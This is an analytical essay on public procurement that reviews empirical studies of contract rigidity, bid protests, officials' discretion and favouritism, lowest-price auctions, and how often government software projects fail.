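The model predicts that contracts exposed to public scrutiny will be more rigid than private ones, especially where political competition is strong. *Rigidity of Public Contracts* (Moszoro, Spiller and Stolorz, 2016) tests this on 206,677 documents that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 1998 to 2013. Removing filings that couldn't be classified and those from finance and public administration left 20,200 "public" contracts and 123,543 private ones. The main comparison uses 7,190 commercial contracts, such as licenses, sales and purchases.

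"Public" contracts here are, unusually, those filed by utilities, such as power and water companies, and by partly regulated businesses, such as telephone companies. Government agencies don't file with the Commission.

A program counted keywords in seven categories and adjusted for the length of each contract. Penalty terms included "penalty", "fine" and "sanction", and evaluation terms included "obligation", "quality" and "scrutiny". Utilities' contracts were about 25% longer than private ones and used terms for arbitration, evaluation, litigation and penalties roughly 30% more often. Words that suggest flexibility, such as "reasonable" and "good faith", were about equally common in both.

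The three economists compared the public contracts with the results of elections for state governor. Where the governor had won by less than 10 percentage points, contracts were about 26% longer, and arbitration and litigation terms were 32% and 23% more frequent, respectively. Contracts were also longer in a governor's third year in office, which the economists interpret as caution before the fourth-year election. The link between close elections and contract length appeared only when the economists controlled for fixed differences between states. Private contracts showed no similar pattern.

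The most relevant result for software may be that the study found no significant difference between utilities and private companies in the "design" category, which comes closest to a product specification. The test was crude, because the category's only keywords were "anticipation", "planning" and "scenario". The study is better evidence about legal terms than about long lists of requirements. Moszoro and colleagues also had no data on the value or duration of the contracts, and utilities may buy different things than private companies do.

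A French study, *Political Contestability and Contract Rigidity* (Beuve, Moszoro and Saussier, 2015), avoids some of these problems by comparing contracts for a single standardized service from a single provider. According to the later version, *Political contestability and public contract rigidity*, the provider ran car parks and signed the contracts between 1985 and 2009 with 132 public authorities and 24 private customers. The public contracts again had more rigid clauses than the private ones, and the number was highest where elections were close.

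Neither study can show why officials wrote a particular clause. A town might put strict penalties in a parking contract because its officials fear attack, or because they want to protect drivers from a careless operator, and a close election could strengthen both motives. The contract texts also don't show whether rigid contracts led to worse parking.

### How often bidders protest

US bid protests give some idea of how large the threat is. These figures for protests at GAO come from Mondaq's *Examining GAO's Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on Bid Protest Statistics*:

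| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Share of rulings for the protester | Share of cases with some relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 15% | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 13% | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 31% | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 16% | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 14% | 52% |

Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* attributes the rise in 2023 to one large purchase that drew many protests. Filings have fallen 39% since 2016.

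GAO upheld only 53 protests in 2025, about 3% of the cases it closed. Yet protesters got something in 52% of cases. Bradley's *Inside GAO's 2025 Bid Protest Report* (2025) explains that this figure, GAO's "effectiveness rate", also includes cases in which the agency took corrective action voluntarily. An official who expects a protest therefore has about an even chance of having to make some concession. Some of the agencies that acted voluntarily had presumably made real mistakes, but others may have given in to a weak protest because fighting it would have delayed the contract longer.

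The direct expense of a protest is small. Moszoro and colleagues describe contracting at the East Bay Municipal Utility District in Oakland, California, based on information from an insider. A protest there typically costs the agency $5,000 to $15,000, and advertising the contract again costs $20,000 to $30,000, apart from any increase in the contract price. If officials fear protests, it is more likely because of delay and embarrassment, which these figures leave out. According to the same account, the district avoids disputes by writing prescriptive specifications that give bidders objective criteria, allowing no exceptions to them, and comparing bids on total cost.

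Congress tried to discourage weak protests by including a "loser pays" provision in the defense authorization act for 2026, which financially penalizes unsuccessful protesters in certain circumstances. Three lawyers from Covington & Burling argued in Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025) that the statistics show no wave of frivolous protests. In Moszoro and Spiller's model, such a penalty makes a challenge more expensive, so officials should need less rigidity to protect themselves.

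### Kelman's study and the reforms of the 1990s

Steven Kelman had blamed a fear of discretion nearly two decades before Spiller published his theory. His interest began with a story about the Veterans Administration paying four times too much for nursing home beds, according to *Steve Kelman* (2007), a profile in the trade magazine GCN. In *Procurement and Public Management* (1990), Kelman studied how rules against collusion between vendors and officials affected the results of federal computer system purchases. He combined case studies of agencies with surveys of computer managers in government and in large companies. The government managers were less satisfied with their vendors than the company managers were.

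Kelman argued that the traditional system kept officials from using what they knew. Agencies commonly ignored a vendor's past performance when they awarded a new contract. This was an informal rule, like the habit of buying from the low bidder. A vendor that had disappointed the agency could compete on equal terms with one that had served it well, so vendors had less reason to do more than the contract required.

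The managers worked with the systems they were judging, so their opinions are useful evidence of whether the systems suited their users. But satisfaction is an indirect measure of quality, agencies and companies buy different systems, and managers who resent procurement rules may be quick to blame them.

Kelman got the chance to change the rules in 1993, when he joined the Clinton administration. The FAR then ran to about 1,900 pages, and the Defense Department's supplement added more than 1,800. Congress passed reform laws in 1994 and 1995. Under a new statement of principles, officials could assume that a sensible practice was allowed if no law or regulation prohibited it. Officials from 23 agencies signed pledges to consider contractors' past performance and to use government credit cards for small purchases. In 1998 the Brookings Institution gave procurement reform the only A it awarded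 to any specific part of the administration's "reinventing government" program.

Nearly 20 years later, Kelman (2017), in *'Reinventing government,' 25 years later*, was much less enthusiastic about the results. Buying had become less frustrating. Before the reforms, a colleague at the Defense Department had waited four months for a $40 Dictaphone, and a $1 million contract for IT services typically took 18 months to award. But Kelman could not point to a general improvement in the quality or price of what the government bought. IT projects still regularly ran over budget, finished late and performed worse than planned. Contracts differ too much for easy comparison, but he thought a clear improvement would have been visible anyway.

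He blamed a shortage of people to manage contracts after the award. The number of contracting officials fell by 21% during the 1990s, and the Defense Contract Management Agency lost half its staff. Procurement spending then more than doubled between 2001 and 2008, while the contracting workforce grew by only 8%. Kelman admitted that the cuts were part of the same program as his reforms, and that he had not objected to them internally.

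This explanation fits the years after 2001 better than the 1990s. Kelman judged that resources for managing contracts probably didn't decline in the 1990s, because purchase cards and simpler ordering had reduced the work. He also noted that performance had been poor before the cuts, when agencies had far more staff. So the reforms may have helped less than he expected even with enough staff. Kelman had no comparison group of unreformed agencies, so we can't tell from his account how much either factor mattered.

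### How a general law becomes a rigid requirement

Officials can also feel bound by rules that don't exist. Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the non-profit Code for America and served as US deputy chief technology officer, describes how this happens in her 2023 book *Recoding America*. Congress passes a law in general terms. Each level of government below it makes the law more specific, usually by choosing the safest reading, until the people writing a contract receive an instruction they believe they have no power to question.

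One of her examples is the ground control software for a new generation of GPS satellites, which the Air Force was buying from Raytheon. The contract required an enterprise service bus, a layer of software that passes messages between other programs. The bus made a simple exchange of data slower and more complicated, but the people on the project believed the law required it. That law, the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, required agencies to develop a sound and integrated architecture for their information technology. Government-wide guidance and then Defense Department guidance made this more specific, until the contract required one kind of software.

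This can happen without any threat from a losing bidder or political opponent, as long as officials at each level worry about being the one who failed to comply. Pahlka also describes a federal technology manager who had trained his team to have no opinions about requirements. If someone asked for a concrete boat, they would build one, so that it wouldn't be their fault when it went wrong.

Pahlka chose her cases to illustrate a problem, so they can't show how common it is. But they suggest that loosening the law may change little if the guidance on applying it stays the same.

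### The case for strict rules

Kelman set out the serious arguments for rules at length before answering them. Rules preserve what an organization has learned, so officials don't each have to rediscover the benefits of competition. They also give vendors certainty. A contractor that knows the government won't reimburse advertising can plan better than one that knows only that it won't reimburse "unreasonable" costs.

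One can also defend rules while accepting that they sometimes produce bad decisions. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out that rules stop wise officials from making the best decision in order to stop bad officials from making a terrible one. Someone who trusts officials will mostly see the first effect, but anyone who expects a few of them to take bribes or give contracts to relatives may accept many mediocre purchases to prevent the worst ones.

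Kelman replied that this works only if the rule usually gives a good result, and he doubted that procurement rules do. Many exist mainly to prevent abuse and were never meant to produce good purchases, and they are hard to change when they turn out badly. Still, he accepted that corruption can ruin quality as well as waste money, since good companies are the most reluctant to bid when they expect the contract to go to an official's friend.

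The law professor Steven Schooner, who had worked with Kelman in government, thought the reforms had gone too far. In *Fear of Oversight*, Schooner (2001) argued that they had favoured efficiency and discretion over transparency, integrity and competition. Officials gained more freedom just as Congress was cutting the staff who oversaw them and as lawsuits and protests by contractors fell sharply. Schooner considered that fall a loss because a company that protests in its own interest also checks the government's work, at a time when few others do. Protests can therefore be useful to taxpayers even though Spiller's official fears them as opportunism.

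Fewer protests don't prove that misconduct increased, and the scandals of the period did not discredit the whole reform. When some employees used government purchase cards to buy things for themselves, agencies added checks but kept the cards.

Equal treatment and open competition require an agency to announce how it will choose and to give losing bidders something they can check, but not to list 800 requirements. The claims agency could announce that it will favour the system that lets caseworkers find a claim fastest, run the same trial for every bidder, and publish the times. That would leave officials less room for favouritism than scoring written proposals does, and would reward the system that caseworkers can use.

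## Natural experiments on open specifications, price rules and officials' discretion

Theory can explain why rigid purchases might go wrong, but not how often they do or by how much. Comparing agencies that write long specifications with agencies that write short ones wouldn't answer those questions, because the first group may have harder projects or weaker staff. Ideally, an economist would assign the rules to agencies at random, but governments rarely allow this. Sometimes, though, a reform, a court case or an arbitrary cutoff in the law puts otherwise similar buyers or vendors under different rules. Economists call this a natural experiment.

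A regression discontinuity is a natural experiment that uses a cutoff. Suppose a government funds every proposal that scores at least 70 points. Firms that scored 71 are probably about as good as firms that scored 69, so if the first group does much better in later years, the funding is the likely reason. The comparison fails if someone can raise a favoured firm's score to 70. It also provides little evidence about firms that scored 40 or 95.

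### Open and specified research competitions

The closest test of specification comes from the US Air Force, which gives small firms research awards under the federal Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program. Traditionally, the Air Force named the technology it wanted, such as a way to measure the health of high-impedance resistive materials. In May 2018 it also began to run open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of competition in *Opening Up Military Innovation*.

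The experiment varied how much the buyer specified but not how it chose winners. In both kinds of competition, evaluators independently scored each proposal's technology, team and commercial potential, and the budget determined how many of the top-ranked firms got an award. A firm could not improve its chances by asking for less money. However, an open award was worth about $50,000 for three months' work and a specified one $150,000 for nine months, which should have favoured the specified awards.

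The main sample consists of 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Howell and colleagues compared firms on either side of the award line and followed them until January 2023:

| Outcome after the competition | Effect of an open award | Effect of a specified award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | +11.4 percentage points | No significant effect |
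| Venture capital investment | +12 points | No significant effect |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | No gain, possibly a fall |
| Highly original patent | +7 points | No significant effect |
| Repeat SBIR awards | No effect | An increase, only weakly significant |

The first row matters most to the military because it can use SBIR-funded technology only through a separate contract. But the later contract doesn't have to be for the technology in the original proposal. The study links firms, not products, so it shows that open awards turned more firms into military suppliers, but not how well their products worked. The 11.4-point estimate is also imprecise, and Howell and colleagues advise caution about its size, though the effect remained in many alternative calculations.

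Evaluators could have biased the comparison by raising the scores of favoured firms to get them over the cutoff. However, there was no unusual cluster of firms just above it, and a single evaluator would have found it difficult to move a firm across. Of the applicants, 81% had a score on at least one of the three criteria that would have put them on the other side.

A more serious objection is that the open competitions attracted different firms. About 10% of their applicants already had venture capital, compared with 2% in the competitions with fixed specifications. If the results came entirely from better applicants, the Air Force could have achieved the same results by keeping its specifications and putting more effort into recruiting those firms.

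Howell and colleagues found that adjusting for the firms' age, size and field of technology barely changed the results. Among 507 firms that had applied to a specified competition before entering an open one, an open award still raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points and of a highly original patent by about 11. The effect on venture capital was no longer significant after the same adjustments, so differences between applicants may explain part of that result.

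The third test compared specified competitions with each other, using data going back to 2003. Proposals for a tightly defined topic should resemble one another, so the economists used a text-analysis program to measure how varied the proposals for each topic were. Firms that won in less specific topics later produced more and better patents than firms that won in more specific ones. Winning a highly specific award reduced patenting. Winners in less specific topics also seemed to get more military contracts, though the evidence for this was weaker, and there was no clear difference in venture capital or repeat awards.

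This last comparison is the most relevant to ordinary purchasing. An agency that needs a claims system can't invite vendors to propose anything they like, but it can describe the problem more broadly. The Energy Department's SBIR topics are closer to that, since they usually cover a whole field, such as solar hardware and software. An earlier study by Howell found that winning firms did benefit.

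Howell and colleagues think open competitions worked because firms knew about useful technologies that the military had never heard of. That advantage will be smaller when an agency replaces software it has used for 20 years. The Air Force could also make many small awards and accept that most would produce nothing useful, whereas the claims agency needs one system that works. The first award paid only for a feasibility report.

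### What Turin gained and lost by choosing the lowest price

Turin's city government began awarding public works contracts to the lowest bidder in January 2003. Like most Italian authorities, it had previously used an auction that considered only price but automatically rejected the lowest bids.

Suppose ten firms offer discounts of 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 20, 24 and 35% off the maximum price. Officials leave out the highest and lowest discounts and average the rest, which gives 17%. They then average the discounts above 17%, again leaving out the highest, which gives about 20.7%. The largest discount below that figure wins, so the contract goes to the firm that offered 20%, although two others offered lower prices.

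Firms in such an auction try to guess what the others will bid, and a group of firms can control the average by coordinating. Turin changed its rule after a court case in which about 95 firms were accused of forming eight cartels, and the surrounding county followed two months later. The central government then challenged both reforms in court, which kept other authorities from copying them until the law changed in 2006.

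*Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2013) used this accident of timing. It measured how results changed in Turin and subtracted the change over the same period at similar authorities that had kept the old auction. This method, called difference-in-differences, prevents a general rise in construction costs, for example, from looking like an effect of the new rule. The contracts were mostly simple road jobs worth between €300,000 and €5 million.

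| Effect of the switch | City of Turin | County of Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, as a share of the maximum price | +12 to 14 points | About +8 points |
| Cost overrun, as a share of the maximum price | +4 to 7 points | About a third of the city's, not significant |
| Delay, as a share of the agreed time | +19 to 39 points | About a third of the city's, not significant |
| Days from opening the bids to the award | +24 to 34 | +35 to 59 |

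The city saved about €180,000 per contract at the award, then lost between a third and a half of that saving when contractors renegotiated. It still paid less than before, but its roads took longer to finish.

The county did better after the award, possibly because it checked bids more carefully. Italian officials can ask a low bidder to justify its prices and can reject the bid if they don't believe the answer. These checks added more time in the county than in the city. Decarolis concluded that screening prevents the worse performance but costs about a third of the initial savings, because bidders who expect it offer smaller discounts. But the county had other reasons to be careful, since it had less money for overruns and roads were one of its few main responsibilities.

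These results support the theory that the lowest bidder will often need more money later. They don't show that lowest-bid awards are worse than awards that consider quality, since Turin's old auction ignored quality too. Some of the savings probably came from disrupting the cartels. Decarolis also had no direct measure of quality, so a contractor that laid thin asphalt but finished on time and on budget would count as a success.

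Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, studied a buyer that had chosen suppliers on price alone, then began to rate their work and count the ratings in later auctions. The share of audited items that met safety and quality standards rose from 25% to 90%, at virtually no cost to the buyer. All the suppliers improved, so the gain didn't come only from replacing bad ones.

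That is a much larger improvement than any in Turin, and it supports Kelman's old complaint that agencies ignored vendors' past performance. But a rating can reflect only what an inspector can check, so a software buyer copying the method would first have to decide what to inspect.

### Contracts just below a legal limit

Many governments give officials more discretion over small contracts than over large ones. In Italy in the early 2000s, officials could more easily invite a limited group of firms to bid on contracts worth less than €300,000. Above that threshold, they nearly always had to hold an open auction.

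*The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compared construction contracts just below and just above the limit. Those just below were about 13 percentage points more likely to go through the discretionary procedure, and about 5 points more likely to go to a firm that had won another contract from the same buyer within a year. Such repeat wins averaged about 10%.

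Officials might give a firm repeat awards out of favouritism or because it had done well, so the three economists looked at procurement outcomes. In the main sample, discretion had no clear effect on the number of bidders, the winning discount, the duration of the work or renegotiation. Among contracts very close to the limit, discretion appeared to shorten the work. Repeat winners also finished faster than comparable firms. In their summary on VoxEU, the economists concluded that productive relationships may outweigh corrupt ones in Italy, but warned that the balance could differ in less heavily regulated countries.

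They had to leave out road contracts because suspiciously many were worth just under the limit, which suggests that officials had adjusted the values. A follow-up paper, *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2022), studied this behaviour across about 10,000 Italian public bodies. Ministries, the road authority and other bodies with appointed heads often kept contracts just under the limits, but municipalities and provinces, whose leaders face elections, did not.

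Officials who kept a contract under the limit broke the law, but their projects finished sooner, with shorter delays and smaller overruns. They chose contractors less likely to go bankrupt and rehired the same ones more often. The effect on price was mixed. When a 2006 reform moved the limits, officials used less discretion and results got worse, especially at the bodies with appointed heads. The economists suggest that elected leaders followed the rules because a scandal could cost them votes. If so, the fear of attack that Spiller described made the elected leaders' projects worse.

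The United States has a similar limit, below which federal officials can choose a vendor from informal quotations instead of the full formal evaluation that larger contracts generally require. The government raised the limit from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of the 2011 fiscal year, so officials could start using informal quotations for contracts between those values.

*Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) compared these contracts before and after the change, using as a baseline smaller contracts that had always qualified for the simple procedure. Under the simple procedure, cost overruns fell by $2,800 per contract, or 32% of the average. Delays fell by 5.7 days, or 7%, and contract modifications and terminations each fell by about 7.5%.

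The contracts in the two periods differed somewhat, because the new limit also led agencies to buy more. Carril estimates that they awarded about 4,100 additional contracts a year and spent over $500 million more. Officials would previously have dropped some of these purchases to avoid the paperwork. Carril argues that the extra purchases strengthen the result, because if strict rules had mainly been stopping wasteful purchases, the additional contracts should have lowered average performance, but it improved.

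Carril also built a model, which estimated that the strict procedure costs the agency and the vendor an average of $12,800 per contract. In the model, the best limit for the government would have been about $345,000. Saving $12,800 matters a great deal on a $120,000 purchase but is trivial on a $12 million claims system, where the case for discretion would have to depend on better results.

### Favouritism in Hungary and Italy

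Discretion has had worse results in other countries. A Hungarian reform let officials use a high-discretion procedure for contracts below a certain value, and Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that many contracts were valued just below that threshold. Discretion raised prices, led officials to choose less productive contractors and benefited firms with political connections. To study these effects, Szucs matched the contracts to companies' accounts and to records of politicians who held positions in those companies.

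In *Discretion and political favoritism*, Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) studied Czech reforms from 2012 and 2016 and again found contracts clustered around the limits. An earlier Czech study by Palguta and Pertold linked such contracts to suppliers with anonymous owners.

Coviello and colleagues point out that the earlier Czech study and Szucs's original analysis had no data on what happened after the award. Hungarian agencies could therefore have been paying more for better work. That seems unlikely, because the winners were less productive and had political connections, but price data alone can't rule it out.

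Evidence of favouritism also comes from Italy, which raised the limit for negotiated contracts from €500,000 to €1 million in 2011. Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio, Mocetti and Orlando studied the effect on municipal public works, in research discussed in VoxEU's *Public procurement*. They found that more contracts went to politically connected firms and that the winning firms were less productive.

National institutions alone can't explain the difference between Italy's good and bad results. The kind of public body may be part of the explanation. In the manipulation study, the gains came mainly from ministries and the road authority, while Baltrunaite and her co-authors studied municipalities, where local politicians are more likely to have ties to local builders. But the periods and contract sizes also differed, and no study has tested this explanation directly.

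Discretion may also improve performance even when it increases the risk of corruption. Carril cites *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2020) as evidence of this. The paper studied Italian auctions using a confidential database of firms and officials under investigation for corruption.

### Honest officials and able ones

To decide how much discretion to give officials, a government needs to know how much money it loses to corruption and how much to inefficiency. In 2009 the economists Bandiera, Prat and Valletti estimated both for standard goods bought by Italian public bodies. They called corruption "active waste" because the official gains from it, and inefficiency "passive waste" because nobody does.

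*Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2018) reports their results. If every public body had paid as little as the buyers at the 10th percentile of prices, spending on these goods would have fallen by 21%. Inefficiency accounted for 83% of the waste and corruption for 17%. Buyers with more autonomy also paid below-average prices and showed no more corruption, according to Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo's summary.

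These figures suggest that a rule which prevents corruption but makes honest officials less efficient could easily cost more than it saves. But they come from Italy under rules that already limited corruption, so the 17% could rise if the government removed those rules. They also cover goods whose prices economists can compare, such as the same product bought by two offices. Economists can't make that comparison for custom software, because no second office buys the same thing.

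Rigid rules are one of several possible causes of inefficiency. Some offices are better at buying than others. A study of Russia by Best, Hjort and Szakonyi attributed 60% of the price differences for the same product to the officials and organizations that bought it.

Decarolis and colleagues measured how bureaus' competence affected US federal contracts from 2010 to 2015. They used an annual survey of federal employees to rate 98 bureaus on cooperation, skills and incentives. Simply comparing the bureaus' contracts would underestimate the benefits of competence, because better bureaus tend to handle harder contracts. The economists therefore used employee deaths to identify changes in competence that were unrelated to the difficulty of the contracts. When an unusual number of well-paid staff die, a bureau becomes less competent.

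They estimated that raising every bureau to the level of NASA's Glenn Research Center, which ranked at the 90th percentile, would reduce cost overruns by about $103,000 per contract and delays by 54 days. Over the six years, this would have saved about $13.5 billion. Cooperation among staff mattered more than skills or incentives. In their view, this is because a good purchase requires legal, technical and financial specialists to work together, both before the award and when the contract needs changing.

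This method assumes that deaths affect contracts only by making the bureau less competent. But a death could also delay a project directly, for example if a grieving team stops work or nobody else can sign a document, and the estimates would then overstate the value of competence. Even so, an effect this large would help explain why Kelman's reforms disappointed him.

These studies together support discretion for officials who are both able and honest. Carril estimates from a model that officials who share their agency's aims handle a little over 82% of US purchases. If all the other officials abuse their freedom, discretion still does more good than harm as long as the harm from an average abuse is less than about 4.6 times the benefit of an average good decision (0.82 / 0.18). If the figure were 50%, the harm could be no larger than the benefit. But Carril inferred the figure largely from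 contracts performing worse under strict rules and did not observe officials' honesty, so it can't serve as independent evidence that American officials deserve more freedom.

A government that doubts its officials' honesty could still let them use their judgment to choose suppliers, and then publish how each contract turned out. That would make it harder for officials to keep rehiring a friend who delivers late. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo recommend combining discretion with checks on performance, but note that most countries don't collect the data or don't let researchers see it.

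### From roads and research to software

Most of this evidence comes from construction, standard goods and research awards. None of these studies measured whether people could do their work with a delivered software system, or tested a change from fixed prices to another form of payment. Nearly all the contracts in Carril's data were fixed-price both before and after the reform.

Delays and overruns might even be misleading for software. A vendor that spends an extra month fixing the nine-screen search will look worse on both measures than one that delivers the bad version on time. Carril checked for this problem using the IT Dashboard, a federal website on which agencies' chief information officers rate major IT projects from 1 to 5. He matched 390 projects to 3,576 contracts and compared the ratings with an index that combined overruns, delays, modifications, terminations and whether the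 agency had awarded the contract in the last week of the fiscal year:

| Chief information officer's rating | Average contract performance index |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | −0.214 |
| 3 | −0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.038 |

Higher values mean better performance, so projects whose contracts ran smoothly tended to have better ratings. Most of the difference is between the worst projects and the rest, so the index is more useful for identifying a project in serious trouble than for telling an adequate system from an excellent one.

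Moving to the simple procedure raised the same index by about 0.03, roughly the gap between a rating of 3 and a rating of 4. The IT sample was too small for Carril to repeat the main analysis on it, so this doesn't show that the reform improved software by one point. The ratings come from officials in the agency that bought the system, who may not use it every day.

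## Records of many software projects: failure rates, low bids and contract types

Other researchers have collected records of many software projects and looked for patterns. Some records include how useful the client found the software. But when two groups of projects differ, the cause may be their contracts or the buyers who chose those contracts.

### How often government software fails

American reformers often say that only 13% of large government software projects succeed. Carnahan, Hart and Jaquith gave state legislators and budget officials that figure in the *State Software Budgeting Handbook*, when they worked at 18F, a software team inside GSA. It also appears on 18F's *Deliver successful technology projects*, a website of personal views from current and former federal employees. Jaquith (2025) told Michigan legislators in *Reducing IT Project Risk* that the share was 11%.

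Both figures come from the Standish Group, a firm that surveys software projects and sells advice on running them. According to the handbook's footnote, the 13% covers projects worth at least $6 million in Europe and the United States. A project counts as a success only if it finished satisfactorily, on time and within budget, so the other 87% includes useful systems that arrived a month late.

Standish's first report, from 1994, put the success rate for all software projects at 16%, and researchers have criticised its methods ever since. In a column in Communications of the ACM, Robert Glass quoted Standish as saying that it had approached IT executives, "asking them to share failure stories". If Standish collected its projects this way, a high failure rate would be expected.

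Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, objected that Standish judged success only by how well a project matched its estimates of cost, time and functionality, and penalised errors in only one direction. Suppose the claims agency estimates 10 million for its system and pays 11 million, while a neighbouring agency estimates 20 million for the same system and pays 15 million. The claims agency made the better estimate and paid less, but only its neighbour stayed within budget. Eveleens and Verhoef warned that this definition gives managers a reason to make worse estimates.

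The widely quoted average cost overrun of 189% comes from the same 1994 report. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006), in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns*, compared it with other surveys and found reasons to doubt it. Their earlier review, *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, gave Standish's figure as 89% and the average in other surveys as 30 to 40%. Standish's figure may appear as both 89% and 189% because a final cost of 189% of the estimate, which is an overrun of 89%, was mistaken for an overrun of 189%.

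Failure rates also vary because researchers count different things. Jørgensen's *Failure Factors of Software Projects at a Global Outsourcing Marketplace* cites three surveys in which clients or vendors cancelled 9%, 11% and 11.5% of projects, against 31% in Standish's early data. In the survey that found 11.5%, the rate rose to 26% under a broader definition of failure, which counted projects with poor or fair scores on most measures of performance. Counting every project that was late, over budget or different from its specification typically gives 50 to 80%. The software engineer Barry Boehm pointed out that even cancelling a project can be the right decision if nobody needs the system any more.

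Jørgensen's Norwegian studies from 2015 to 2017 covered about 1,000 projects in business and government. *What makes software projects successful* (Jørgensen, 2018) reports that around 10% failed, meaning that the client cancelled the project or got little or no benefit from it. Another 30 to 40% had a problem with benefits, quality, cost, time or efficiency, and 50 to 60% were acceptable or better on all five. Jørgensen could not be sure the samples were representative, but if "failure" means a system that is of little use to anyone, a rate near 10% is more believable than one near 87%.

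Cost overruns are concentrated in a minority of projects, which these averages don't show. In a 2011 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier compared the planned and actual costs of 1,471 IT projects. The average overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran by 200% on average. A sixth of 200% is 33%, which is more than the overall average, so the other projects must have cost slightly less than planned on average. An agency can therefore buy several systems without trouble and then lose more on one project than it saved on the rest. A study of a few dozen projects may include too few of these large overruns to show what causes them.

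### Systems that meet the contract and disappoint the client

Critics complain about software that complies with the contract but still serves its users badly, and most failure rates don't measure this. An exception is the figure in Jaquith's testimony that 46% of the systems in $35 billion worth of Defense Department spending met their written specifications but failed to meet real needs. The slide credits a military symposium and doesn't explain how anyone measured real needs, so the figure is weak evidence.

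Standish Group's *CHAOS Report 2015* (2015) allows a rough estimate, for software in general, of how often projects deliver what was planned but don't satisfy the customer. Standish had a database of more than 25,000 projects from the previous five years and had added a new definition of success. The traditional definition required a project to be on time, on budget and reasonably close to its planned features. The new one replaced the planned features with a satisfied customer. In 2015, 36% of projects succeeded by the traditional definition and 29% by the new one. Therefore at least 7% of all projects met the traditional definition without satisfying the customer, which is at least about a fifth of the projects that met it.

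Jørgensen (2016), in *A Survey on the Characteristics of Projects with Success*, asked 63 Norwegian professionals about their last completed project. Their answers similarly showed that finishing on time, on budget and with the specified functions was a poor guide to whether the client benefited. This adds to the doubts about judging software contracts by delays and overruns.

Standish also rated how precise each project's goals were, expecting clear goals to help. Projects with precise goals succeeded 22% of the time, and those with vague goals 38%. This is at best weak evidence against detailed specifications, because a goal is not a list of requirements. Small projects may also have vaguer goals, and they do far better in Standish's data however precise their goals are.

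### Public and private projects

Government projects did worst in the 2015 Standish data, though not by much. They succeeded 21% of the time and failed 24%, compared with 24% and 23% for telecom companies and 35% and 16% for retailers, the best group. If strict purchasing rules were the main cause of bad software, government projects should have done clearly worse than private ones.

Standish itself advised against comparing industries without first considering other differences, such as the size of their projects. Across all industries, size made an enormous difference:

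| Size of project | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 61% | 7% |
| Moderate | 24% | 12% |
| Medium | 12% | 26% |
| Large | 11% | 30% |
| Grand | 6% | 43% |

If half of an industry's projects were small and half were large, its success rate would be 36%. An industry that did equally well at each size, but had only a fifth of its projects small and the rest large, would have a success rate of 21%. These are close to the actual rates for retail and government, so project size could explain the whole gap. The well-known 13% success rate for large government projects is also no lower than Standish's rates for large projects in general. The definitions may not match exactly, but the comparison is not evidence that government makes large projects fail.

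Recent Norwegian evidence is similar. In a doctoral thesis, Moløkken-Østvold (2004) found that projects with public clients were likely to overrun by more than comparable private ones. By 2015, however, Jørgensen found about the same success rate in both sectors, and he thought Norwegian agencies had become better at buying IT. His later article *IT-utvikling i norsk offentlig sektor* ("IT development in the Norwegian public sector", 2025) is subtitled "better than its reputation, but much that can be better".

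Equal results for public and private projects don't show that rigid purchasing is harmless, though, because many Norwegian agencies don't buy that way. In a set of public projects that Jørgensen's group studied closely, more than half used hourly or similarly flexible contracts. Private companies can also write long specifications and insist on a fixed price. To learn whether these practices matter, researchers have to compare projects with and without them.

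### Low bids on an online marketplace

The largest set of records on low bids comes from vWorker, a website where clients posted small software jobs and developers bid for them. Jørgensen obtained data on 785,326 jobs and almost 4.8 million bids from 2001 to 2012. Most of the developers were individuals or small companies in low-cost countries, and more than half of the jobs came from American clients. He dropped jobs with only one bidder and jobs worth less than $100, which left 111,487 jobs.

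Jørgensen counted a job as a failure if the client rated it 3 or lower out of 10, or if it was cancelled after a dispute that went to arbitration. By this definition, 28% of the jobs failed. He measured a client's focus on price by how far the chosen bid was below the average bid. If three developers bid $300, $400 and $500 and the client picks the cheapest, the chosen bid is 25% below average and the score is 0.25. He measured a developer's skill by earlier clients' ratings and the share of earlier jobs that had failed.

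He then estimated how each of these affected the chance of failure when the others stayed the same. A bid 25% below average went with a 9% rise in failures, in his summary. Strictly, the 9% is a rise in the odds, meaning the number of failures for each success. The last column below converts the odds into failure rates, starting from a job with the average 28% risk:

| Difference between two otherwise similar jobs | Change in odds of failure | New failure rate |
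|---|---|---|
| Chosen bid is 25% below the average instead of at the average | +9% | 30% |
| Client's own record has 10 points more failures | +13% | 31% |
| Developer's record shows 15% failures instead of 5% | +33% | 34% |
| Earlier clients rated the developer "medium" instead of "good" | +44% | 36% |

So the direct effect of a low bid is small, at about two extra failures in 100 jobs. Jørgensen attributes this effect to the winner's curse.

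A focus on price also had an indirect effect, because price-focused clients tended to choose developers with slightly worse records. Jørgensen found a failure rate of 22% for jobs whose developers had records typical of those chosen by the least price-focused clients, and 30% for jobs whose developers had records typical of those chosen by the most price-focused clients. This difference was much larger than the one made by the low price itself.

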